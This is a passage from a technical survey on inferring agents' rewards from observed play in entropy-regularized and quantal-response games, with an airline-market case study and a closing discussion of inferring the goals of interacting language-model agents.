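|---|---|---|
| They add up | 1 | 100 times |
| Pairs of rivals can interact | 2 | 10,000 times |
| Unrestricted | 5 | 10 billion times |

If the effects are additive, d is 1 regardless of the number of rivals, so assuming additivity saves even more data than expected from the earlier count of opponent policies.

### Confidence sets for weak variation

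The analyst also has to estimate the rivals' policies. Suppose there are 1,000 observations from each kind of town, and B's observed rates are 50% and 51%. The standard error of the difference is about 2.2 percentage points, more than twice the difference itself, so the analyst can't be sure which kind of town B prefers.

A conventional confidence interval treats B's rates as known. In this example, it would extend about 17.5 on either side of the estimated effect of competition. That is wide, but it still wrongly excludes larger effects. Liu and Lin instead use a method that goes back to Anderson and Rubin (1949), which tests each candidate reward separately. For a candidate effect t, the analyst computes

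(difference in A's average payoff) − t × (difference in B's rate)

and keeps t if sampling error could explain the result. The error in B's rate is multiplied by t, so it matters most for large effects. Here, even an enormous t gives a result only about 0.45 standard errors from zero, so the analyst can't rule out large effects in either direction, and the interval is infinite. With the same observed rates, it would become finite only with more than about 19,000 observations from each kind of town.

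For a full game, Liu and Lin estimate the sampling error by repeatedly drawing markets at random from the data and redoing the whole first step. They prove that, in large samples, the resulting set contains the true reward with the intended probability, no matter how little the rivals' policies vary. The set is larger when they vary less.

They tested this on a simulated entry game with one rival and 2,000 markets. The next table shows the widths of 95% intervals for the best-measured parts of the reward.

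| Spread of the rival's policies (η) | Part that ignores the rival | Part that depends on the rival | How often the set contained the true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 0.11 | 8.77 | 95% |
| 0.05 | 0.12 | 2.69 | 90% |
| 0.10 | 0.11 | 1.21 | 91% |
| 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.58 | 89% |
| 0.40 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 94% |

As the bound predicts, the width of the interval for the part that depends on the rival is roughly inversely proportional to η. In another simulation, with two rivals and a spread of 0.093, the interval for the interaction between them was 3,756 times as wide as the interval for the part that does not depend on them.

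The new sets need a fairly large sample to be reliable. With 8,000 markets, they contained the true reward 95% to 97.5% of the time in the three designs tested. With 500 markets, coverage was as low as 73% in one design. But conventional intervals can fail even in large samples. With two rivals and 8,000 markets, those for the parts of the reward that depend on rivals contained the true value only 75% to 78% of the time.

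### American and Southwest

Liu and Lin also examined how much one could learn from US airline records about how Southwest Airlines affects American Airlines' payoffs. They stress that this is a diagnostic of the data, not an estimate of the effect. The records cover routes between the 40 largest cities from 2016 to 2019, and an airline counts as active on a route if it has at least 12 departures in a quarter. This gives 2,204 route-quarters on 241 routes where both airlines appear.

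Southwest was active in 95.4% of these route-quarters, so only about 100 of them show what American does when Southwest is absent. The state combines demand (low, medium or high) with whether each airline was active in the previous quarter, which makes 12 states. To find variation in Southwest's policy, Liu and Lin divided the records into six groups by period and route length, giving 72 combinations of state and group. Half of these combinations have eight observations or fewer.

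The observed spread of Southwest's policies across the six groups was 1.24, out of a maximum of 2. Most of this could be noise, because samples of this size would produce a spread of up to 0.80 in 95% of cases even if Southwest had followed the same policy in every group. Correcting for noise reduced the spread to 0.68. Liu and Lin also tried four other ways of defining the states and groups, and in three of them, noise alone could explain the observed spread. An analyst can run this check before estimating any rewards, because it uses only the rival's behavior.

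American's reward has 48 unknown values, and the equations have rank 42, so they identify some of the ways in which the reward could depend on Southwest. But the 95% interval for the best-measured of these is 52.7 logit units wide, while American's observed log-odds span only 8.9 units. (A logit unit is one unit of log-odds, or a reward difference equal to the temperature.) The data also can't reject the hypothesis that American's reward doesn't depend on Southwest at all.

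The rank was even less informative in a version with 60 states. More than half of the combinations of state and group had no observations, yet the equations still had rank 192 out of a possible 240. Smoothing assigns a probability to every action even without data, and these probabilities affect the rank in the same way as those estimated from data.

These intervals probably understate the uncertainty. The method assumes that American's reward is the same in all six groups, but jet fuel cost 36% more in the second half of the period, and short routes differ from long ones in other ways. Some of the variation in Southwest's policy may also reflect differences between routes that affect American's profits directly. The discount factor, assumed to be 0.95, matters less. Lowering it to 0.90 increases the width from 52.7 to 60.8, and raising it to 0.99 reduces the width to 49.6.

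As a rough benchmark, Liu and Lin suggest that narrowing the interval from 52.7 to 8.9 units would take about 35 times as much independent data. By the same reasoning, about six times as much real variation in Southwest's policy would be enough, but Southwest is almost always present on these routes, so its policy doesn't vary that much.

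## When play is not a single logit equilibrium

In their airline study, Liu and Lin pooled quarters of data from many routes. Their intervals are valid only if the airlines played the same equilibrium on all the routes in a group, chose with logit noise, and acted independently of each other given the state. Most of the results so far need similar assumptions, and if an assumption is false, more data doesn't correct the inferred rewards.

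### When the equilibrium is unique

Like Freihaut and Ramponi, Villin and Dimitrakakis write that entropy-regularized games have a unique equilibrium. Cen, Chen and Chi (2022) contradict this in *Independent Natural Policy Gradient Methods for Potential Games*, noting that potential games can have several equilibria even with entropy regularization. In a potential game, whenever one player alone switches strategy, a single function changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. *EvoQRE* (2026), a paper on traffic simulation, guarantees only that at least one logit equilibrium exists.

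A simple potential game shows how the number of equilibria depends on the temperature. Two players choose between two actions, and each gets 1 if they choose the same action and 0 otherwise. If one player chooses action 1 with probability q, the other gains q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 on average by choosing action 1 instead of action 2. Each player's probability rises with the other's, so in equilibrium both must have the same probability p, and

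log( p/(1 − p) ) = (2p − 1)/λ.

One solution is always p = 1/2. Near it, a small increase in one player's probability raises the other's by 1/(2λ) times as much. If λ is above 0.5, this factor is less than 1 and there is no other solution. If λ is below 0.5, there are two more solutions. At λ = 0.25, the players choose action 1 with probability 97.9%, 50% or 2.1%, depending on the solution.

High temperatures make the equilibrium unique in other games too, including the earlier stag hunt, because very noisy agents hardly respond to what the others do. *DICE* (Xie, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) proves uniqueness for a broad class of games when regularization outweighs the agents' influence on each other, but warns that this condition can be too strict for systems of large language models.

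One-shot zero-sum games have a unique equilibrium at any temperature. Suppose there were two, (μ, ν) and (μ', ν'). Write u_1 for player 1's expected payoffs from each action against ν, u_2 for player 2's against μ, and u_1' and u_2' for the same payoffs in the other equilibrium. Consider the sum

(μ − μ')·(u_1 − u_1') + (ν − ν')·(u_2 − u_2').

Suppose a zero-sum game with payoff matrix R has two logit equilibria, (μ, ν) and (μ', ν'). Since u_1 = Rν and u_2 = −Rᵀμ, the two terms in the sum (μ − μ')·(u_1 − u_1') + (ν − ν')·(u_2 − u_2') cancel, so the sum is zero. In a logit equilibrium, u_1 equals λ_1 log μ plus a constant, and u_2 equals λ_2 log ν plus a constant. The same sum therefore equals λ_1 (μ − μ')·(log μ − log μ') + λ_2 (ν − ν')·(log ν − log ν'), which is positive unless the two equilibria are the same. Since the sum is zero, they must be the same.

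The argument works whenever the sum can't be positive. *Soft-Bellman Equilibrium in Affine Markov Games* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2023) proves uniqueness under a condition of this kind for Markov games in which each player moves through its own states and the other players affect only its reward.

When players share a state, even a zero-sum Markov game can have several equilibria. The uniqueness mentioned earlier holds if each player's entropy bonus is subtracted from the other's payoff, as in *Decoding Rewards in Competitive Games*. It can fail if each player gets its own bonus and the other loses nothing. Suppose that matching actions in the first period leads permanently to a state where actions don't affect payoffs, and mismatching leads permanently to one where each player can take 10 from the other in every period by playing action 1. Let the temperature be 1 and the discount factor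 0.9. In the state where actions don't matter, both players randomize evenly and collect entropy bonuses with a discounted total of 6.9 each. In the other state they hardly randomize, and their gains cancel. Both therefore want to match in the first period, which produces three equilibria, where both choose action 1 with a probability of 99.8%, 50% or 0.2%.

### Data from several equilibria

The equations for fitting rewards use the policies that the agents play, so several equilibria cause no problem if all the data come from one of them. In the matching game, let x be the advantage of action 1 when the other player chooses action 1, and y the advantage of action 2 when the other player chooses action 2. In the first equilibrium, the equation is 0.979x − 0.021y = 0.958, which the true values x = y = 1 satisfy.

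Suppose the analyst has one observation from each of many pairs, half of which play the 97.9% equilibrium and half the 2.1% equilibrium. In the pooled data, each player chooses action 1 half the time and seems indifferent. The true rewards still fit, but so do rewards of zero. With an uneven mix, the true rewards no longer fit. If 70% of the pairs favor action 1, its pooled frequency is about 69%, and an analyst who assumes x = y will conclude that matching is worth 0.53 instead of 1.

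Economists can't easily assume that a game has only one equilibrium. According to Aguirregabiria and colleagues, dynamic games typically have multiple equilibria, and the known conditions for uniqueness are restrictive. In one example, the conditions are that the game ends at a fixed date, the firms are identical, and only one firm can invest in each period. Dropping any one of them allows several equilibria.

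An analyst can look for a mixture in two ways. The first is to check whether the players' choices are independent given the state, as they are in a single equilibrium. In the even mix above, independent choices at the pooled frequencies would match 50% of the time, but pairs actually match 95.8% of the time. The second is to compare each pair's frequencies with the pooled ones, if the record for each pair is long enough. Neither test shows that multiple equilibria are the cause. A rumor that both players hear would also correlate their choices, and pairs may differ because their rewards differ.

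The simplest remedy is to estimate policies separately for each market. This requires long records and works only if each market stays in the same equilibrium. With short records, the analyst can instead estimate the mixture of equilibria. In a two-player game with two actions per player, a mixture of two equilibria has five unknowns: the share of markets in one equilibrium and four choice probabilities. Observing each market once gives only three independent joint frequencies. With three independent choices per market, from a third player or from repeated play, there are seven frequencies and seven unknowns, which is generally enough to separate the equilibria.

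Once the equilibria are separated, the second one gives the equation 0.021x − 0.979y = −0.958, and the two equations together have the unique solution x = y = 1. The rewards and the kernel are the same in both equilibria and only the opponent's policy differs, so multiple equilibria can supply the variation that an experimenter would otherwise have to create. They can't replace a second kernel, though, and the method relies on the markets having the same rewards.

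### Predicting which equilibrium comes next

Even an analyst who knows the rewards exactly may not be able to predict behavior. Suppose both players in the matching game receive a subsidy for choosing action 2, with λ still at 0.25.

| Subsidy for action 2 | How often players choose action 1 in each equilibrium |
|---|---|
| 0 | 97.9%, 50% or 2.1% |
| 0.10 | 96.5%, 60% or 1.3% |
| 0.26 | 88.5%, 82% or 0.7% |
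| 0.27 | 0.7% |

If the players start in the first equilibrium and adjust gradually, they will probably stay close to it until the subsidy reaches about 0.266, where that equilibrium disappears. Someone who fits a smooth trend to the effects of smaller subsidies will miss the collapse.

A selection rule can narrow the prediction. *Predicting Human Behavior in Unrepeated, Simultaneous-Move Games* (2013) discusses the principal branch, which starts from uniform play at a very high temperature and follows the equilibrium as the temperature is gradually lowered. In two-player games with two actions and two strict equilibria, this branch leads to the risk-dominant equilibrium. In the stag hunt, that equilibrium is stag, because stag is the better choice against a partner who is equally likely to choose either action. In the unsubsidized matching game, neither action has this advantage, and the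 principal branch stays at 50% at every temperature.

Real players would probably leave that equilibrium. If each expects the other to choose action 1 with probability 51%, both respond by choosing it with probability of about 52%, then 54%, and so on up to 97.9%. *Stability of Mixed-Strategy-Based Iterative Logit Quantal Response Dynamics in Game Theory* (2013) uses such repeated responses to separate stable from unstable equilibria, and compares them with experimental results from ten games. Five results fell in the stable range. Three were in the unstable range but closer to a stable QRE than to the mixed Nash equilibrium, and two were closer to the mixed Nash equilibrium. Stability is therefore a reasonable but not reliable guide to observed play.

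### When the noise isn't logit

The logit formula converts the frequency of a choice into the size of a preference. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok proved that QRE can fit any behavior in a one-shot game if the noise distribution is left unspecified. For example, suppose one of two actions is worth 1 more than the other, but the player chooses it only 10% of the time. QRE fits this behavior if the private shocks favor the worse action by 1.1 with a probability of 90% and the better action by 9.9 with a probability of 10%. These shocks average zero, and the player always takes the action with the higher total payoff. An analyst who allows such shocks can't tell which action has the higher reward.

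Goeree, Holt and Palfrey responded with regular QRE, which requires players to choose better actions more often and to choose an action more often when its payoff rises. This rules out the shocks in the example, but we can infer only the order of an agent's preferences from it. The street vendor who went to the beach 73.1% of the time must prefer the beach on average, but the difference in average payoff could be 0.01 or 100.

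QRE also becomes testable if the same people play several games with different payoffs and the noise distribution stays the same. Melo, Pogorelskiy and Shum (2016), in *Testing the Quantal Response Hypothesis*, developed a test that works for any such distribution. Let u_j^m be a player's expected payoff from action j in game m, and π_j^m the probability that the player chooses it. For any sequence of games that returns to its starting point, QRE implies

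Σ_m Σ_j ( u_j^(m+1) − u_j^m ) π_j^m ≤ 0.

This condition is called cyclic monotonicity. With two actions, it means a player can't choose an action less often when its advantage over the other grows. The general inequality holds because the average payoff of the best action, shocks included, is a convex function of the expected payoffs, and the slopes of that function are the choice probabilities.

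Melo and colleagues applied the test to laboratory data from variants of matching pennies, where one player wants to match and the other wants to mismatch. They rejected QRE when they pooled all the players, but couldn't reject it for more than half of the individual players. They conclude that people differ considerably, so pooling can make QRE look false even if it describes many individuals well. The individual tests also had less data, which makes a violation harder to detect.

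The test requires known payoffs, which an analyst trying to infer rewards doesn't have. The analyst can use known changes in payoffs instead. If a firm's choice doesn't affect the future and its rivals' policies stay the same, logit noise implies that a tax of 2 shifts the firm's log-odds exactly twice as much as a tax of 1. Observing many tax rates would reveal the shape of the noise distribution.

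The shape of the noise distribution matters most for rare actions. If an agent takes one of two actions 1% of the time, the implied difference in value is 2.5 standard deviations of the noise under logit and 2.3 under normal noise. At 0.01%, the figures are 5.1 and 3.7.

### Whether future entropy counts

In the entropy-regularized games defined at the start, an agent's value includes the entropy bonuses it will collect later. Some definitions of QRE for Markov games leave out these bonuses, so the agent still chooses noisily, but only rewards count toward its future value. Yu, Song and Ermon (2019) define QRE this way in *Multi-Agent Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, but their own model includes future entropy. Chen and colleagues also include it, and point out that earlier versions of Markov QRE are inconsistent with soft-optimal policies.

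To see what happens if an analyst confuses the two, take an agent that ignores future entropy. Let r and P be its averaged reward and kernel, and let W(s) be its expected discounted reward from state s. Its policy is proportional to exp(Q(s, a)/λ), where Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[W(s') | s, a]. Taking logs gives Q(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + C(s) for some function C. Averaging over the agent's own actions gives W(s) = C(s) − λ H(π(· | s)). Substituting for C(s) and Q(s, a) yields

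r(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + λ H(π(· | s)) + W(s) − γ E[W(s') | s, a].

The single-agent theorem gives the same formula without the term λ H(π(· | s)). An analyst who wrongly assumes that the agent values future entropy will therefore recover, up to shaping, its reward minus λ times the entropy of its policy in each state. The agent will seem to dislike states in which it acts unpredictably. Wrongly assuming that the agent does not value future entropy adds the same term, so the agent will seem to like those states.

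The example of the firm alone in its market, which stays 90% of the time and enters 20% of the time, shows how large the effect can be. The discount factor is 0.9, and the other assumptions are as before.

| | Future entropy counts | Future entropy doesn't count |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly profit | 0.33 | 0.17 |
| Sunk cost of entry | 3.58 | 3.58 |
| Incumbent stays after a tax of 1 per month | 46.8% | 26.2% |

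The entropy of the firm's policy is 0.33 when it is an incumbent and 0.50 when it is an outsider. If future entropy counts, being in the market lowers the firm's entropy next month, so its profit must be higher to explain why it stays.

Ignoring future entropy can also give a single agent several consistent policies. With a profit of 0.17 and the same entry cost, the firm could also stay 71% of the time and enter 6% of the time. Expecting to leave soon makes staying less valuable, which makes leaving more likely. An agent that counts future entropy has only one optimal policy.

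Whether future entropy should count depends on where the noise comes from. It should count if the noise comes from private payoff shocks, because the firm will receive the payoffs from favorable shocks, but not if the noise consists of mistakes that bring no benefit. Behavior in one environment can't show which convention is right, because under each convention some reward fits that behavior.

### When agents react to each other's actions

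Yu and colleagues' own model doesn't assume that agents choose independently. The agents take turns revising their actions, and each picks a new action with logit probabilities given what the others are currently doing:

π(a | s, b) = exp( Q(s, a, b)/λ ) / Σ_a' exp( Q(s, a', b)/λ ).

In this model, the agents' joint policy is the distribution over joint actions that play converges to after many revisions. In the matching game at λ = 0.25, the players match 98.2% of the time and use each action equally often. The joint policy is always unique, so there is no need to select an equilibrium.

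With one observation per pair, this is hard to distinguish from an even mix of two logit equilibria, in which pairs match 95.8% of the time. Observing each pair repeatedly would help, because a pair in one equilibrium keeps using the same action, whereas a pair in Yu and colleagues' model uses both.

Seeing how an agent responds to each opponent action would reveal much more about its reward. An and Du (2026), in *DIML*, prove that in a one-shot game, these responses determine the differences in payoff between the agent's actions for every opponent action b. Only one constant for each b remains unknown. The single-agent argument extends this to Markov games. A reward fits if and only if, for some function C,

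R(s, a, b) = λ log π(a | s, b) + C(s, b) − γ E[V(s') | s, a, b],

where V(s) is the average of C(s, b) over the opponents' actions. With M states and B joint actions of the opponents, C has MB free numbers. In the two-firm market that makes 8 instead of 12, and in the five-firm market 512 instead of 992. What remains is shaping, plus rewards that depend only on the state and the opponents' actions and average to zero.

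Yu and colleagues build on a single-agent method that learns a function g(s, a) + γh(s') − h(s), where g represents the reward and h absorbs potential shaping. They report that, under suitable assumptions, g recovers the true reward up to a constant. This guarantee doesn't automatically carry over to games, because the term C(s, b) varies with the opponents' actions and h, which depends only on the state, can't absorb it.

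Even assuming that rewards depend only on the state isn't always enough to identify them. In the two-firm market, suppose we add 10 to firm A's reward whenever B was in the market last month, and always subtract 9 times the probability that B is in this month. This added reward depends only on the state, and it is a shaping term that A can't influence, so it doesn't affect A's behavior. A state-only reward can be identified up to a constant only if, for every nonconstant function of the next state, there is at least one current state where the agent's actions affect the function's expected value. In Yu and colleagues' experiments, the recovered rewards correlated strongly with the true ones, but this doesn't rule out errors like the one above.

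Another difficulty arises when the agents' interests conflict. Suppose two players take turns revising their actions in matching pennies, with a payoff of 1 and a temperature of 1. Player 1 wants to match and player 2 wants to mismatch, and each gets the outcome it wants on 73.1% of its moves. If the record shows the actions just after player 2 moves, they match only 26.9% of the time. An analyst who infers player 1's responses from this record will conclude that player 1 wants to mismatch.

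Yu and colleagues acknowledge that the joint policy may not reproduce the assumed responses. They cite results showing that the mismatch is small when the responses are estimated from a large dataset. Such responses are nearly consistent with each other because they all come from one joint distribution, but responses derived from conflicting rewards may be far from consistent.

The model also gives wrong answers if the agents choose independently. In the 97.9% equilibrium of the matching game, each player chooses action 1 with the same probability whatever the other does. The analyst would infer that both players prefer action 1 by 0.96 regardless of the other's choice, and would miss that they want to match. If both players respond to the same rumor, the analyst may instead infer that they care about each other's actions when they don't.

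### Agents that are still learning

An agent that is still learning may be responding to its opponents' past play rather than their current policies. Some learning rules lead to a logit equilibrium, so an analyst could discard the early data. Sokota and colleagues prove that their learning method approaches the QRE of a two-player zero-sum game exponentially fast. If payoffs are at most 1, their bound on the distance to equilibrium halves about every 70 steps at a temperature of 0.1 and about every 6,900 steps at 0.01. Cen and colleagues prove slower convergence for potential games, where the starting point can determine which equilibrium the agents reach.

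The early data can also be informative. If each player in the matching game expects the other to repeat its last action, then at λ = 0.25 each copies the other's last action 98.2% of the time. Suppose player 1 has just chosen action 1. Player 2 will then choose action 1 with a probability of 98.2%, regardless of its own last action. Player 1 will choose action 1 with a probability of 98.2% if player 2 has just chosen action 1, but 1.8% if player 2 has just chosen action 2. No logit equilibrium can explain this unless player 1's reward depends on last month's actions. An analyst who knows the learning rule can instead recover the true values, x = y = 1, directly from player 1's responses.

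An and Du developed a method for agents that learn more gradually. Each agent keeps a score for every action. After each round, each score moves a fraction α of the way toward what the action would have earned against the opponents' latest actions. The agent then chooses by the logit formula, with some random exploration. The method searches for the payoffs that make the whole sequence of recorded actions most likely under this rule. It doesn't assume the agents reach an equilibrium, but their identification theorem covers only the simpler case in which agents respond directly to the opponent's current action.

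The tests used simulated agents whose payoffs came from a random neural network, from congestion charges or from subsidies for a public good. The method recovered payoff differences well when it used the correct learning rule, even with hundreds of agents. Its predictions were poor in every setting when it used incorrect learning parameters, such as the wrong temperature. An incorrect learning rule can distort the estimated payoffs. For example, if α is 0.1 but the analyst assumes that agents respond fully to the last round, the effect of an opponent's action on payoffs will appear to be about a tenth of its true size.

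A more cautious analyst could assume only that the agent has low regret, meaning that no fixed action would have earned it much more on average. For a one-shot game repeated T times, this gives one inequality for each action a':

(1/T) Σ_t [ R(a', b_t) − R(a_t, b_t) ] ≤ ε.

Many learning rules satisfy these inequalities, so the analyst doesn't need to know which of these rules the agent uses. But a reward of zero also satisfies them, whatever the agent does. The analyst therefore can't infer from the inequalities that the agent prefers any outcome to another without assuming something about the size of its rewards.

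## Inferring the goals of interacting AI agents

People who observe AI agents bargaining, setting prices or working in a team usually want to know how the agents would behave with different partners. Because of the averaging ambiguity, an agent that cooperates with its current partners may have a reward that favors cooperating with anyone, or one that favors hostility when its partners behave differently. Observers can reduce this ambiguity more with AI agents than with firms, because they can rerun software with new partners. But inferring a reward also requires a model of how the agent chooses, and the logit model describes language models' choices less well than people's.

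### Do language models make logit choices?

Most studies of this question tell the models the payoffs and check whether their choices follow the logit formula. This is the reverse of reward inference, since the payoffs are known and the noise in the choices is unknown.

Zhao, Jain and Subramanian (2026), in *Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium*, collected 201,600 one-shot choices from six OpenAI models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5, in twelve games with two actions per player. They measured misfit by the relative entropy between the observed outcomes and the best-fitting logit equilibrium. The misfit averaged 0.243 when AI models played each other and 0.009 for people in the same games. The logit model therefore gave the AI outcomes about 22% less probability, in geometric average, than their actual frequencies, compared with 1% less for people. Sampling noise can't explain the gap, because it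 would add only about 0.0075 with 200 pairs of choices per game and pairing.

The method may explain part of it, because each fit used one temperature for both players, although 30 of the 36 pairings joined two different models. If each player had its own temperature, a logit equilibrium could match any independent choices in these games as long as each player favored its better action. Zhao and colleagues' alternative model has four adjustable parameters per game and hardly does better, at 0.235.

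Foster (2026), in *Do Language Models Mix?*, tested six newer models, including Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, in a version of matching pennies. Row chooses Top or Bottom and wants to match, while Column chooses Left or Right and wants to mismatch. In one version, Row wins eight times the base prize u for matching on Top and Left, and all other prizes are u or 2u. If Row plays Top with probability p and Column plays Left with probability q, a logit equilibrium with a common temperature requires

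log( p/(1 − p) ) = u(8q − 1)/λ

log( q/(1 − q) ) = u(1 − 2p)/λ.

The more often Row plays Top, the more Column avoids Left, which makes Top less attractive, so p can't exceed about 85% at any temperature. But when the models reasoned before answering, all six chose Top between 95% and 99.7% of the time. These rates are easier to explain if the models expected Column to choose evenly, because Top is then better by 3u.

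The size of the prizes also had little effect on the models' choices. At a fixed temperature, and with the same expectations about the opponent, a tenfold increase in all prizes should multiply the log-odds by ten. A model that chose an action 34% of the time would then choose it about 0.1% of the time. In Foster's data, no model's average share moved by more than 4.4 percentage points. This may be because the prizes were hypothetical. But if a model responds only to the ratios between payoffs, an analyst can't use its reaction to a one-dollar tax to find the scale of its rewards.

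Some of the apparent noise came from the order in which the prompt listed the actions. When the two actions were equally attractive, the open-weight model Gemma 4 picked whichever came first in all 1,440 replies, so it chose Top half the time overall. An analyst who pools the prompts will conclude that the model is indifferent, while one who analyzes each prompt separately will get infinite log-odds for the first action, which reflect only its position.

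### Beliefs about the partner

Ferraz, Houf and Ferrea (2026), in *The internal anatomy of strategic choice in large language models*, had four open-weight models play all 144 two-player games in which each player has two actions and strictly ranks the four outcomes, with payoffs from 1 to 4. They related each choice to the payoff difference against an opponent equally likely to choose either action, rather than fitting an equilibrium. For two versions of Qwen2.5 and one of Llama 3.1, the estimated temperature was about 0.5, so these models chose an action worth 1 more about 88% of the time. People's choices depended about half as much on the payoff difference. The fourth model, GPT-OSS, which reasons before it answers, was closer to people in its sensitivity to this difference, but it chose the action recommended in game theory more often than the other models did.

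If an agent expects its partner to choose each action equally often, an analyst inferring the agent's rewards has to use that expectation in the equations instead of the partner's actual policy. For the street vendor from an earlier section, the beach is better by 4 when B is there and worse by 2 when B is at the station. If the vendor expects B to choose evenly, its choices reflect an average advantage of 1 for the beach. If B actually goes to the beach 90% of the time, an analyst who assumes equilibrium and already knows the −2 will solve 0.9x − 0.2 = 1, where x is the beach's advantage when B is there, and get x = 1.3 instead of 4.

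Varying B's policy makes this worse if the vendor's expectations never change. The vendor will behave the same way against every version of B, so the analyst will conclude that the vendor doesn't care where B is.

Other explanations give payoffs an even smaller role. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) treats language models as players who reason a fixed number of steps ahead, a number that depends mainly on the type of game. *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) finds that a base model plays famous games well partly because it has memorized which action goes with each game's name. If so, cooperation in a game that resembles a textbook example is weak evidence of what the model would do with unfamiliar payoffs.

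### Fitted noise in longer games

Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026), in *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, estimated logit noise in repeated play of a bluffing game. Each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6, claims to have that number or a higher one, and can challenge the other's claim. Converted to temperatures, their estimates run from 0.9 for GPT-4o-mini to 1.9 for Claude Haiku 4.5. But assuming that each model bluffs at a fixed rate predicted new choices at least as well as any logit equilibrium they tried. They also disclose that the payoff formula behind the estimates differs from the payoffs in the game the models played, so the temperatures are at best rough summaries.

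Their repeated prisoner's dilemma shows how a preference can be mistaken for random choice. The models cooperated in about nine rounds out of ten, yet the estimated temperature was infinite, which would mean they chose at random. Defection had the higher payoff in most rounds under the assumed formula, and a logit agent can't choose the lower-payoff action more often than the higher-payoff one, so random choice was the closest fit. An analyst who had treated the reward as unknown would have concluded that the models preferred to cooperate.

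Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Strategic Reasoning Evaluation through Behavioral Game Theory*, fitted a related model, which combines logit noise with a varying number of reasoning steps, to 22 older language models in 13 one-shot games. They estimated both parameters separately for each game, so the noise could differ between games. However, inferring rewards across several environments requires a temperature that stays the same or changes in a known way.

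### Sampling temperature

Language models have a second temperature, the sampling temperature τ, which controls how they pick each token (a word or part of a word). The program raises each token's probability to the power 1/τ and rescales the results to sum to one. If the model's answer is a single token, this divides the log-odds between actions by τ. Fitting the logit formula then gives an estimate of λτ, where λ is the temperature that would fit at τ = 1. Pechon-Elkins and Chun therefore warn that their estimates mix the model's preferences with the sampling settings. They used τ = 1, while Zhao and colleagues requested 0.8.

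With longer answers, the sampling temperature τ can change which action the model chooses most often. Suppose a model begins its reasoning with one of four openings. At τ = 1, the first has a probability of 40% and always leads to cooperation, and the other three have 20% each and always lead to defection, so the model defects 60% of the time. At τ = 0.5, each opening's probability is proportional to the square of its probability at τ = 1, which is 0.16 for the first and 0.04 for each of the others, so the model cooperates 57% of the time. An analyst who treated τ as ordinary choice noise would infer opposite preferences from the two settings.

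### Training that penalizes distance from a reference policy

Developers often train a language model to earn a reward while staying close to a reference policy, usually an earlier version of the same model. In the notation used for single agents, the objective is

E[ Σ_t γ^t ( r(s_t, a_t) − λ D(π(· | s_t), π_ref(· | s_t)) ) ],

where D is the relative entropy between the two policies. Expanding D turns this into the entropy-regularized problem with the reward r + λ log π_ref. The optimal policy is therefore proportional to π_ref(a | s) exp(Q(s, a)/λ), and the rewards that fit it are

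r(s, a) = λ log( π(a | s)/π_ref(a | s) ) + V(s) − γ E[V(s') | s, a].

If the analyst knows the reference policy, everything in the earlier sections still applies, with log(π/π_ref) in place of log π. In a game, r is again the reward averaged over the partners' actions. If the analyst ignores the reference policy, they will mistake its tendencies for the agent's goals. For a one-shot choice with λ = 1, the table shows what an analyst should infer about an agent that cooperates 90% of the time.

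| How often the reference policy cooperates | Reward for cooperating, relative to defecting |
|---|---|
| 50% | 2.20 |
| 90% | 0 |
| 99% | −2.40 |

In the last row, training rewarded defection, and the agent still cooperates mostly because its predecessor almost always did.

If the reference policy is unknown and could be anything, behavior says nothing about the reward. To see this, take any reward r and any policy π that gives every action a positive probability. Let V solve

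V(s) = −λ log Σ_a π(a | s) exp( −Q(s, a)/λ ), with Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ E[V(s') | s, a].

This equation has exactly one solution because its right-hand side is a contraction, as in the soft Bellman equation. We set π_ref(a | s) = π(a | s) exp((V(s) − Q(s, a))/λ). These probabilities sum to one in every state because of how V was chosen, and π is the optimal policy for r with this reference.

Real training applies the penalty to whole responses, not only to the final action. In a one-shot choice where the training reward depends only on the final action, the formula still holds for actions, because training multiplies the probability of every response ending in the same action by the same factor. If training also rewards politeness or careful reasoning, the action that tends to come with these qualities will seem more rewarding than it is.

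Even with the right reference policy, the formula recovers only the reward used in training, and only if training came close to the optimum. It also averages that reward over the partners the model met in training. A model with fixed weights doesn't re-optimize its policy when it meets someone new, so the analyst's equations should use the training partners' policy, which outsiders rarely know.

If the penalty is on distance from the previous version instead of a fixed reference, it leaves no such trace once learning has settled. Xie and colleagues use such updates to steer teams of language models toward a logit equilibrium. Their fine-tuning method's average accuracy on six reasoning and planning benchmarks was 8.5 points higher than that of comparable methods. If such a team reaches the intended equilibrium, its choices are logit by design. But its temperatures can vary by agent and state,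 so an outsider who doesn't know them has one more unknown for each agent in each state.

### What an observer can control

An observer who can run the agents has several advantages over an economist with market records. Restarting an agent from the same state gives independent observations, including in states that normal play rarely reaches. If the observer can read the model's token probabilities and the answer is a single token, one query gives the probability of even a rare action. Sampling would take about 100,000 answers to see an action with a probability of 0.01% ten times. When the model reasons at length before answering, the observer still has to sample, because many different texts can lead to the same action.

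The observer can also replace a partner with a simple program that follows a known policy. The observer can then carry out the designs described earlier, including the active probing that *Learning Rewards in Strategic Games* tested on simulated followers.

However, an agent can respond to a new partner only if it knows how that partner behaves. The observer has to either describe the partner in the prompt, which changes the agent's instructions, or let the agent play enough rounds to find out, which changes its memory. Either change could also alter the agent's goals.

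### Whether goals stay fixed

An observer can combine data from several runs only if the agent's reward is the same in all of them. Suppose an observer compares an agent's behavior with two partners, as in the supermarket example, to learn how much its gain from cooperating depends on whether the partner cooperates. If the second prompt makes cooperation 0.3 more attractive, then no matter how many runs the observer collects, the estimate will be off by 0.5 if the partners cooperate 20% and 80% of the time, and by 30 if they cooperate 50% and 51% of the time.

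Shifts of this size are realistic. Pechon-Elkins and Chun described their bluffing game in three ways meant to be equivalent. With a low number in hand, GPT-4o-mini bluffed 8% of the time under the original description, 67% under a formal one and 65% under a minimal one. Treated as logit choices, these rates imply a change in log-odds of about 3. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 58% to 59% of the time under all three. So some models may be stable enough for this kind of inference, but the observer has to check each one. Only the original description used the word "bluff", and the other two displayed the range of legal claims more prominently, so the observer also can't tell from the bluffing rates whether GPT-4o-mini's goal changed or only its understanding of the rules.

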